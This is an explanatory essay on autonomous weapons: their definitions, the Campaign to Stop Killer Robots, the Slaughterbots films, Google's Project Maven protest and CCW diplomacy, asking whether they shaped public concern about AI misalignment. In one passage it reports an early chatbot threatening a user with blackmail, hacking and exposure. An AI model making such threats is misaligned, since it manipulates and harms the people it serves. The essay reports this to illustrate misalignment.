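# Killer robots, the Slaughterbots film and Project Maven as the public face of AI danger

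## Autonomous weapons, misalignment and the years in question

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Campaigners and newspapers called these weapons "killer robots", and between 2013 and about 2021 they became a leading public image of dangerous artificial intelligence. Much of that image came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people, added to it. So did the 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies machine learning to military data, initially drone video.

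In the same years, other researchers and writers were warning about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Were weapons really the public face of AI danger, and did their prominence increase concern about misalignment, reduce it, or barely affect it?

### Who decides to attack

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The working definitions depend mostly on who decides to attack a particular target.

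A soldier flies a drone by remote control, picks out a truck on its camera feed and fires. The drone is not an autonomous weapon, however far away the soldier is, because a person chose the target. Now suppose that software scans the video, marks a dozen vehicles that look like missile launchers and ranks them. An officer approves two, and the weapon strikes them. This is not an autonomous weapon either, because although the software did most of the searching, the weapon could not strike without human approval. Finally, suppose a ship's crew switches on a gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires at them without anyone's approval. That gun is an autonomous weapon, even if a sailor stands by with a button to stop it.

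Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), approval requires the operator to have selected an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general, so a weapon that seeks out any tank of a given model counts as autonomous, while one that homes in on the tanks of a chosen formation counts as semi-autonomous.

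Campaigners and academics more often speak of a "loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that opened Human Rights Watch's case for a ban, sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) later matched these terms to the Pentagon's, and the legal forum Just Security matches them similarly but more roughly.

| Case | What sets off the strike | Loop term | Pentagon term |
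|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot's command | Human in the loop | Remotely operated platform |
| Software proposes, a person approves | The person's approval | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Weapon attacks unless a person stops it | Sensor data | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Weapon attacks with no human input | Sensor data | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

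Autonomous weapons don't require AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one whose sensors trigger the use of force when their readings fit a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. By that standard, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Militaries already use others that qualify, including ships' close-in guns and certain loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target.

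Human Rights Watch drew the boundary more narrowly in 2012. It classed automatic missile defences as "precursors", kept the term "fully autonomous" for weapons with no human supervision or too little to matter, and concluded that none yet existed. Conn (2018), in *The Risks Posed By Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, took a middle position, that some weapons could strike missiles and radars by themselves but none could specifically target people. Because definitions differed, two writers of the period could agree about what hardware existed while one described autonomous weapons as a future threat and the other as a present fact. The broad definition, which includes supervised weapons, applies from here on.

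Human approval can also be superficial. *Losing Humanity* quotes a US Army lawyer, himself a proponent of such weapons, who warned that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The campaign therefore calls for meaningful human control, under which a person understands each use of force, can stop it and answers for it. American policy sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the directive's earlier version. It requires a senior review of most proposals for such weapons.

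Military AI is a much larger category than autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses the term for any AI-enabled system that armed forces develop or deploy, from logistics and surveillance to targeting. It describes fully autonomous lethal systems as "only an edge case". AI that analyses video or ranks targets for an officer is military AI but not an autonomous weapon. The ICRC excludes such decision aids from its definition of autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon directive, a weapon system that cues and prioritises targets can still count as semi-autonomous, provided the operator chooses which targets to engage.

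Project Maven's software picked out objects in drone footage for human analysts, so it falls outside every definition given above. Anyone who counts the Google protest as one against autonomous weapons would also need to argue that such software leads to them.

### Misalignment and existential risk

An early version of one leading chatbot occasionally produced threats, and one user reported a message threatening blackmail, hacking and exposure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this as its example of misalignment because nobody intended the output. The report says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse. Misalignment is usually defined in terms of an AI's goals. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice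 much research covers only whether an AI behaves as intended.

Misalignment and autonomy in weapons can each occur without the other. The ship's gun is autonomous and aligned when it shoots down exactly the missiles its crew wanted to stop, and the chatbot was misaligned without having any weapon. The two problems overlap when a weapon attacks something its operators did not mean to attack, which the Pentagon directive calls an "unintended engagement". Most of the causes of failure in the directive are familiar, such as coding errors, jamming and human mistakes. The argument about misalignment in advanced AI concerns a different failure, in which a system pursues the wrong goal very competently.

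The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. His definition, which the Alignment Forum's page *Existential risk* reproduces, covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Philosophers still argue over the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, and lists nuclear weapons and synthetic biology beside advanced AI as possible causes. Most misalignment is nowhere near this scale, but the worry is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause such a catastrophe.

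Both ideas had reached the general news by 2015. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. That autumn the entrepreneur Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both men then signed the July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, so newspaper readers saw the same famous names linked to both dangers. The letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), also worked on both. FLI, a non-profit founded in 2014, campaigns on existential risk from AI and later funded *Slaughterbots*.

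### How the CCW decides

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties in 2026. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the CCW is a framework convention with five protocols that ban or restrict particular kinds of weapon. States can add protocols as new weapons appear. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them, which made that ban an obvious model for people who wanted to stop autonomous weapons in advance. Expert talks began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts has continued them since 2017.

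The CCW works by consensus, which in disarmament talks means that no state formally objects. This is less than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that a government may join a consensus while keeping its reservations about the text. A single objection, however, stops a proposal. When only one state objects on the record, others may also have opposed the proposal. Ebo and Prizeman note that in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating forum, other states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects.

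States follow the consensus rule more strictly than the written rules require. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) traces the practice to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another procedure. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions instead concluded their treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008.

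Because talks on autonomous weapons require consensus, they have been long and have produced only modest mandates. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a majority of countries at the December 2021 review conference wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. A small number of major military powers objected, and the conference agreed only to a mandate to "consider proposals". At the start of the next review conference, in November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observer rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

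The Geneva meeting closed five days later with an agreement to begin drafting an instrument, but without the specific mandate for a legally binding ban that nearly 100 countries had favoured and the United States, among others, had opposed. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the meeting, called it a significant step forward. Because a CCW text reflects what the least willing governments would accept, it is a poor measure of how much the other governments, or their publics, cared.

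### From the first report to Google's withdrawal

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records the campaign's first year, and Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity report* gives the founding report's exact publication date. The signatory counts come from Conn.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2012 | Human Rights Watch issues *Losing Humanity*; two days later the Pentagon issues the first version of Directive 3000.09 |
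| April 2013 | The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots begins work |
| November 2013 | The CCW's 117 states parties agree to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014 |
| July 2015 | An open letter calls for a ban; nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers sign |
| April 2017 | The Pentagon sets up Project Maven |
| August 2017 | The heads of 137 AI companies appeal to the UN |
| November 2017 | FLI releases *Slaughterbots* as the CCW's new expert group first meets |
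| April 2018 | A letter from Google employees against Maven becomes public |
| June 2018 | Google tells its staff that it will not renew the Maven contract |

The wave of news about existential risk in 2014 and 2015 came after the campaign's launch and before the film. Neither concern had the public's attention to itself and then lost it to the other, so the order of events cannot by itself show that concern about weapons drew attention away from misalignment or made people more receptive to it.

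### What the evidence can show

Calling weapons the "public face" of AI danger is a claim about salience, which is how readily an issue comes to people's minds or appears in the news, as distinct from how grave they judge it when asked. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* further separates the attention an issue receives from important political actors from the importance that individuals attach to it. One can change without the other. In an example from the political science site Good Authority, a summer of wildfires may push crime out of voters' minds without easing their worry about it. Similarly, a person might find autonomous weapons appalling whenever a pollster raises them and otherwise never think of them.

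Case histories of the campaign, the film and the protest can establish who did what, who funded it and what they won. They are weak evidence about audiences, since a film's view count does not show what viewers concluded about AI. Analyses of news coverage come closer to measuring salience, because they count how often weapons appear alongside other worries such as jobs or privacy. But their results depend on which outlets and search terms the researchers chose, and the publication of an article does not show that readers thought about the issue.

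Surveys do record public opinion, but mostly by asking people about a subject they may not have raised themselves. When Jungherr and colleagues questioned 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. This is good evidence that people dislike it, but does not show whether any of them would have mentioned weapons unprompted. Respondents who saw more risk in AI were also more favourable to military AI, the reverse of what the researchers had expected, though the correlation does not show why. Open questions avoid the prompting but have a flaw of their own. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that even when a pollster asks for the most important "issue", the answers mostly track how bad a problem currently seems.

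Only a survey experiment, which randomly assigns respondents different wordings or information, can show whether a label such as "killer robots" itself changes opinions. But these experiments usually measure the effect of one short text within minutes, while the campaign ran for years amid other news.

Much of the material on whether the prominence of weapons helped or hurt concern about misalignment is argument by people with a stake in one issue or both. These arguments are useful for the mechanisms they propose, such as that a treaty on weapons would give governments practice for governing more powerful AI, or that images of armed drones would lead the public to look for the wrong danger. But even a plausible mechanism may never have operated. The record up to late 2026 offers a partial check, because strong public worry about other AI dangers later on would be evidence against the claim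 that weapons had used up the public's capacity to worry about AI. The record cannot isolate the effect of the weapons campaign, since AI changed enormously in the meantime and gave people new reasons for concern.

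## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its choice of name

Disarmament organisations at first refused to take up autonomous weapons. The scientists and philosophers of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had been warning about the weapons since 2009, and asked experienced campaigners for help. Reporters had been covering military robots with references to *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* since at least 2007, and the campaigners worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts who studies how advocacy groups choose their causes, describes this in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

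Article 36, a small British organisation that works on the harm weapons do, wrote in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* that it was the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban, in March 2012. On 19 October that year, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and founded the campaign. A month later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which made the public case for the new coalition. Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the report was important because it committed a large organisation's staff and money to the cause, and because it separated autonomous weapons from the debate over drones, with which people had been confusing them.

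The London launch followed on 23 April 2013. Some 60 campaigners from about 30 organisations had met the day before to plan their work, and at lunchtime a talking "friendly" robot performed in Parliament Square, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*. Five of the nine organisations on the steering committee were international: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The other four were Article 36, Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Mines Action Canada and the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi.

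Many of the people involved had campaigned against other weapons before. The launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), describes their careers. Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions, and Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the cluster munitions coalition for seven years. Mary Wareham, the new campaign's first coordinator, had worked on both treaties. They again asked for a treaty banning the development, production and use of an entire class of weapon.

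### Why the campaign wanted a ban so early

Governments banned landmines and cluster munitions after these weapons had maimed civilians for decades. Fully autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch defined them, did not yet exist and had harmed nobody, so Human Rights Watch (2015) relied on the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. The experts it cited in 2012 expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, but by 2015 some scientists were predicting them in "years, not decades".

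The launch statement argued for acting quickly because governments find it hard to change course once they have paid for a weapon and written it into their doctrine. *Losing Humanity* added a legal concern raised by Armin Krishnan, who had written a book on the subject. The laws of war allow for military necessity, a principle meant to restrain war. If autonomous weapons proved far superior to all others, armies could claim that this principle obliged them to use such weapons. Human Rights Watch also expected robotics to advance faster than artificial intelligence, so that armies would field armed robots before anyone knew whether software could assess conditions on a battlefield.

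Nobody can know how a weapon that does not exist will behave, and a ban in 2013 would also have ruled out any version that turned out to spare civilians. Keith Wagstaff, a technology writer at NBC News, asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" might hold back technology that could save lives. The ban on blinding lasers is also a weaker precedent than the campaigners suggested, because armies saw little use for those weapons and so lost little by renouncing them. Renouncing robotic weapons would mean giving up a good deal, since by Human Rights Watch's own account militaries value them for needing fewer soldiers, exposing fewer of them to danger and reacting faster.

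The campaign was also more patient with the CCW than earlier campaigns. Landmine campaigners left after one failed conference in 1996, and cluster munition campaigners left after one failed attempt in 2006, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*. The campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years, partly because the pandemic disrupted the talks.

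### The arguments and the replies to them

The laws of war allow soldiers to attack fighters but require them to spare civilians, a rule called distinction. Human Rights Watch argued that machines could not follow it, least of all in wars against insurgents who wear no uniform. In its example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can understand the scene, but a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. A sentry robot that has shot an intruder once may not be able to tell whether he is stunned, pretending or too badly hurt to fight, so it may shoot him again. On this view, better cameras would not be enough, because recognising a threat means understanding what people intend, which a machine without emotions could not do.

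Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who supported developing the weapons, compared machines with soldiers as they actually behave. Soldiers can shoot too soon because they are frightened or angry, or because they want to stay alive. A robot has none of these motives, can take in more information faster, and could monitor the conduct of the soldiers beside it. Arkin admitted it was too early to know whether his approach would work. Human Rights Watch answered that emotion also holds soldiers back. A soldier facing a child who is holding a gun may have the legal right to shoot but still look for another way because he thinks of his own children.

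Argument alone could not settle this, because the answer depended on how often fear makes soldiers kill, how often pity stops them, and how well a machine that nobody had built would perceive its surroundings. The claim that machines would never perceive well enough was a forecast about technology, which made it a risky basis for a permanent ban.

Even if the target is correctly identified, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians outweighs the anticipated military advantage. Suppose an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city. The expected harm changes as cars come and go, and a school bus may turn into the street. The value of killing the leader also changes with the course of the war. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done, and Human Rights Watch thought no algorithm could reproduce that kind of judgement.

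Arkin had designed an "ethical governor", software meant to decide whether a robot may fire. It assigns numbers to factors such as the likelihood that a strike will succeed and the damage it may do to civilians, and combines them with sensor data. The robot may fire only if the attack satisfies every ethical constraint and keeps collateral damage to a minimum, given the target's military importance.

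The difficulty is that someone has to decide how many bystanders' lives a given leader is worth. But human commanders also face that decision, and they could make it before launch, then confine the weapon to a small area for a short time. This reply is convincing for a brief attack on an isolated radar station, but much less so for a weapon that searches a city for hours, because the commander's estimate will be out of date before the weapon fires.

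What if a machine kills civilians unlawfully anyway? Human Rights Watch considered whom a court could punish:

- A commander answers for a subordinate's crimes only if he or she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. With a fully autonomous weapon, the commander might neither foresee the crime nor be able to stop it.
- A programmer would have had to intend the crime.
- Manufacturers rarely pay for what armies do with their products, and a displaced war victim is unlikely to sue one in a foreign court.
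- Destroying or reprogramming the robot would neither deter other robots nor satisfy the victims.

The campaign called this an "accountability gap". A later 38-page report, listed in Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019), covered the obstacles in criminal and civil law at greater length.

The gap is narrower than the name suggests. Human Rights Watch accepted that a commander who knew a weapon might attack civilians and recklessly deployed it would probably be liable, which leaves mainly the harm that nobody foresaw. Governments could cover much of that harm by making whoever orders the weapon into action liable for the results. *Losing Humanity* calls it unfair to punish people for what they could not control, but a commander who expects to be held liable has a strong reason not to deploy an unpredictable weapon. The argument therefore supports new liability rules at least as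 well as it supports a ban.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists sympathetic to regulation, warn against relying on the principle of distinction. They point out that the principle served campaigners well against landmines and cluster munitions, but with autonomous weapons it implies that the weapons become acceptable once they can tell civilians from combatants. In their subtitle, they recommend putting human dignity first. The argument from dignity is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even a lawful target, because it cannot understand what it is taking away.

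The campaign had used this moral language from the start. Williams said at the launch that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line", and Goose called killer robots "repugnant to the public conscience" in a statement by Human Rights Watch (2013). Goose's phrase echoes the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that makes the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" standards for judging weapons.

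Better sensors cannot refute the argument from dignity. But if machines ever killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on human decisions would mean more civilian deaths, and it is hard to see what the extra victims would gain from being killed by a person's choice. Gunners and bomber crews have also long killed people they never saw. Evidence about the public conscience was thin in 2012. *Losing Humanity* conceded that there was no consensus and cited Arkin's own survey, in which more than half of the participants found killing by autonomous robots unacceptable. Arkin had cautioned that the sample could support only descriptive findings.

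The campaign's remaining argument was that killer robots could make political leaders more willing to go to war. Leaders hesitate partly because their own soldiers will die. If robots fight instead, leaders may hesitate less, while civilians in the war zone go on dying. Human Rights Watch cited military experts who believed that drones had already made it easier for politicians to choose force. But human pilots fly those drones. If drones have made it easier to choose war, the reason is that they keep soldiers out of danger, and they would still do so under a rule requiring human control over each attack. The argument also counts against many other technologies that protect soldiers, and *Losing Humanity* calls reducing military casualties a laudable goal.

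The arms race that the launch statement warned about is a problem better suited to a treaty. Each government might abandon restraint for fear that its rivals will, and a common rule can remove that fear if governments can tell whether the others are following it. Checking would be difficult because a drone that needs a person's approval to attack one day might attack without it the next, after a software change.

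### A danger from obedient machines

The campaigners feared what people would do with these weapons and the mistakes the weapons would make. They did not expect the machines to develop aims of their own. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch statement, Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired ICRAC, described killer robots as computer-directed weapons, "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". He worried that an enemy could hack, jam or fool them.

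*Losing Humanity* warns that armed robots could appeal to dictators. Even hardened troops may turn on a ruler who orders them to fire on their own people, but robots "would have to follow orders no matter how inhumane they were".

This is close to the reverse of misalignment. *Losing Humanity* comes closest to discussing misalignment in its chapter on accountability, where it quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's point that an autonomous system may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. It concludes only that blaming the programmer would be unfair.

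A single robotic weapon could always obey a tyrant and still surprise its programmer. For example, it might carry out a general order to fire on a crowd without hesitation, but also mistake a passing ambulance for an armoured car.

The Human Rights Watch report discusses "strong AI", software that matches or exceeds human intelligence, mainly as a possible way to make robots comply with the laws of war. It quotes a law professor who hoped such robots could be "a civilizing force in wars". Human Rights Watch doubts that strong AI will arrive in time and objects that it would still lack compassion. The report does not discuss whether a very capable machine might be dangerous because of its capability, the worry that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought to a wide readership two years later.

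The campaign's documents dealt with who commands an armed machine and whether it can recognise a civilian, but someone who saw only the words "killer robots" beside a still from *The Terminator* could easily have imagined a rebellion of machines.

### The name

The phrase was in use before the campaign. Krishnan's 2009 book was called *Killer Robots*, and Human Rights Watch put the words in the subtitle of *Losing Humanity*. Carpenter writes in Good Authority that the campaigners adopted the term in response to the association with science fiction that had once kept them away. Journalists were going to bring up the films whatever anyone called the weapons, so the campaign might as well take the name and use the attention. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, compared this to advice from *Game of Thrones* about wearing an insult as armour. Campaigners could mention science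 fiction first and then talk about the real world.

The press responded with references to science fiction films. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), published the same day as *Losing Humanity*, opened with "Hollywood-style robots" that could shoot people without permission. When governments and experts first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a headline about Judgment Day for killer robots with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters ran a similar headline with a picture from *The Terminator*.

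In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) examines how the campaigners handled all this. Carpenter interviewed leading advocates at length and observed key campaign events as a participant. These methods are a good way to learn what campaigners intended and how they behaved among diplomats, though they rely on insiders who had an interest in appearing sober.

According to Carpenter's 2014 article, campaigners used the term "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. In reports and in meetings with governments and military lawyers, they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", proportionality and meaningful human control. They gave the campaign a logo of gears and crosshairs and a friendly robot mascot named David Wreckham, hoping to detach the issue from Hollywood. During the Geneva meeting, no campaigner invoked RoboCop or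 the Terminator on the floor. The speakers who mentioned science fiction were supporters of the weapons, who used it to dismiss the campaign's arguments as hype. Carpenter wrote in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that outside the conference room, most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers.

The campaigners did not avoid science fiction as completely as this suggests. The bibliography of *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch. Wareham evidently found the films useful for reaching the public, even while complaining that the headlines were silly.

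Critics accused the campaign of sensationalism. Greg McNeal of *Forbes* called it scaremongering, and Arkin told the Geneva meeting that the coalition's position relied on "pathos" and "hype". Carpenter concluded from survey results that the label did not itself frighten people, though it did seem to affect media coverage. The campaigners themselves had earlier feared that the subject would sound too silly for serious people. The name did not keep governments away, since delegates from 87 countries spoke at that first Geneva meeting, but it did give opponents an easy way to avoid the argument. One expert, for example, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective".

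The campaign's history offers better evidence that governments paid attention than that the public did. A month after the launch, Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, presented a report calling for national moratoria, and by the end of the year Human Rights Watch had recorded an agreement to hold the Geneva meeting. The campaign reported a strong turnout at its first news conference and a lot of interest on Twitter, but gave no figures.

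The campaign was not solely responsible for the coverage, because reporters had been writing about Terminators for six years before it started. It most likely contributed by giving them a steady supply of reports, meetings and quotable experts, and so a reason to return to the subject.

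## The Slaughterbots film and how its scenario compares with weapons in use

AI researchers publicly took up the campaign's cause in July 2015. At a leading AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced an open letter that FLI had helped organise. Two more appeals followed, in 2017 and 2018. *Slaughterbots*, which Russell conceived and FLI paid for, came out between those two appeals.

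### Three appeals from AI researchers

The 2015 open letter's signatories had small, cheap weapons in mind. Its opening paragraph, reproduced in EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015), gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

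The signatories worried most about an arms race. In a passage that Communications of the ACM quotes, they argued that if any major military power pressed ahead, others would almost certainly follow, until autonomous weapons became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Kalashnikov rifles are on battlefields everywhere because they are cheap and easy to get, and the signatories expected autonomous weapons to spread in the same way.

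The text from the Future of Life Institute (2015) made a narrower request than the campaign did. It calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", while the campaign, as the security news site The Cipher Brief pointed out, wanted a comprehensive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. The word "offensive" would have exempted a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but the distinction would have been hard to apply, since a gun that protects a ship also helps that ship to attack.

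The researchers also had professional reasons for signing. In the letter on the Future of Life Institute's website, they compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor, told the institute he did not want to have contributed to techniques that harm people or start wars.

Signers did not have to believe that AI might turn on its makers. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* noted that the ban's supporters included researchers who thought talk of an AI apocalypse was irrelevant and bad for the field. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, had worried that frightened people might target AI researchers.

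In August 2017, Walsh released the second letter, signed by the heads of robotics and AI companies, among them Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They offered the governments in the CCW technical advice from their engineers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). This advice would have been useful, because only a few national delegations included technical experts in AI or robotics, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Manifestos and open letters* (2018) observed. The company heads warned that they did "not have long to act", but Morris (2017) noted that only the accompanying press release asked for a ban.

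The third appeal, in July 2018, was a pledge by its signatories not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, signed as an individual. The pledge had no means of enforcement, and it still allowed signatories to write software that picks out targets for a human officer to approve.

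The two letters and the pledge all gained signatories after publication. The launch figures in the table come from Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), UNSW's *World's tech leaders urge UN to ban killer robots* (2017), and a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *Killer Robots Would Be 'Dangerously Destabilizing' Force in the World*. The later figures come from Conn for the two letters and from the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) for the pledge.

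| Appeal | Signatories at launch | Later count | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July 2015 | Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers, over 11,000 others | Nearly 4,000 researchers | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Company heads' letter, August 2017 | 116 company leaders from 26 countries | 137 company leaders | That CCW governments prevent an arms race and protect civilians from misuse |
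| Pledge, July 2018 | Over 160 organisations, 2,460 people | Over 220 organisations, over 2,800 people | That signatories refuse to help with the weapons, and that governments adopt strong rules against them |

Most of the people who signed the 2015 letter were not researchers. When it had 20,171 signatories, the Future of Life Institute counted 17,190 of them as "other endorsers".

### How Russell and the film-makers produced *Slaughterbots*

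Russell felt that the researchers were failing to explain the danger to the public, journalists or officials. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder, 2017), he described meeting a very senior Defense Department official who assured him, in all seriousness, that the department's experts had ruled out a machine takeover like the one by Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell had come to discuss a different risk. He decided that a video would make the point more clearly.

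Russell wrote a one-page outline and happened to meet some people who could produce it. They wrote a script, and little of the outline survived several rounds of revision. FLI provided funding once the script was roughly settled. The film's central device, a chief executive's sales presentation, was entirely the production company's idea. Russell thought the company probably came up with the title too, though it was one of 10 or 15 candidates. The group had been calling the machines "drones" for lack of a better word. This annoyed American officials, who use that word for remotely piloted aircraft and did not want those drawn into treaty talks.

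The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, walks on stage with a palm-sized drone, which flies off and blasts open a mannequin's skull. He tells the audience that the drones recognise faces, that nobody can stop them, and that a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. The film then cuts to news reports that unknown attackers have used the drones to kill US politicians from one party and, later, student activists. Every drone in the film is computer-generated.

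Russell speaks to the camera at the end and says the film "is more than just speculation", because it shows the result of combining and shrinking existing technologies. He warns that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom".

Russell presented the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event during the first meeting of the CCW's expert group. Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, wrote that more than 70 countries were taking part in the talks that week. The timing irritated opponents of a ban. The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, called the film "sensationalist" and criticised its makers for building a website for the imaginary company. Matt McFarland of CNN also saw a turn towards sensationalism,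 since the campaigners who had written about "armed quadcopters" in 2015 were now warning of "slaughterbots".

The film had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube by 5 December 2017 and over 2 million by 22 December. By the end of 2018 it had more than 70 million views across several social media platforms, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study published by the US government. That total is not comparable with the YouTube figures, because it includes views from platforms that may count a few seconds of automatic playback as a view. Even the YouTube figures are large for a film about arms control, and The Economist, Fox News and the BBC all covered it.

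FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, two weeks before a CCW review conference. The film showed further attacks on civilians, and FLI used it to ask the UN to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It had over 2 million YouTube views by 8 December. Russell had told Crowder in 2017 that a treaty might have to be limited to a similar ban and let navies and air forces use autonomous weapons against submarines and aircraft.

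### Killing on a large scale

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch feared a machine that could not tell a frightened mother from a fighter. The danger in *Slaughterbots* is different because the drones find exactly the people somebody has chosen to kill, and better sensors would only make them deadlier. Their users do not intend to follow the laws of war, so it hardly matters whether the drones can.

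Russell was concerned about how many people one person could kill. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees, he told Crowder, because its software repeats a task as many times as necessary. "It's the same with death," he said. When people do the killing themselves, a massacre needs many willing participants, but a few people with enough money could carry one out if each weapon found its own victim.

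As a result, Russell was less worried about large military robots. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said he thought of autonomous tanks as weapons for wars between major powers, and that there were far cheaper ways to flatten a city. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* quotes Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, as saying that a swarm could kill one category of people and leave everyone and everything else untouched. A government that wanted to seize a city intact, or to murder a minority within it, might therefore prefer a swarm to a nuclear bomb.

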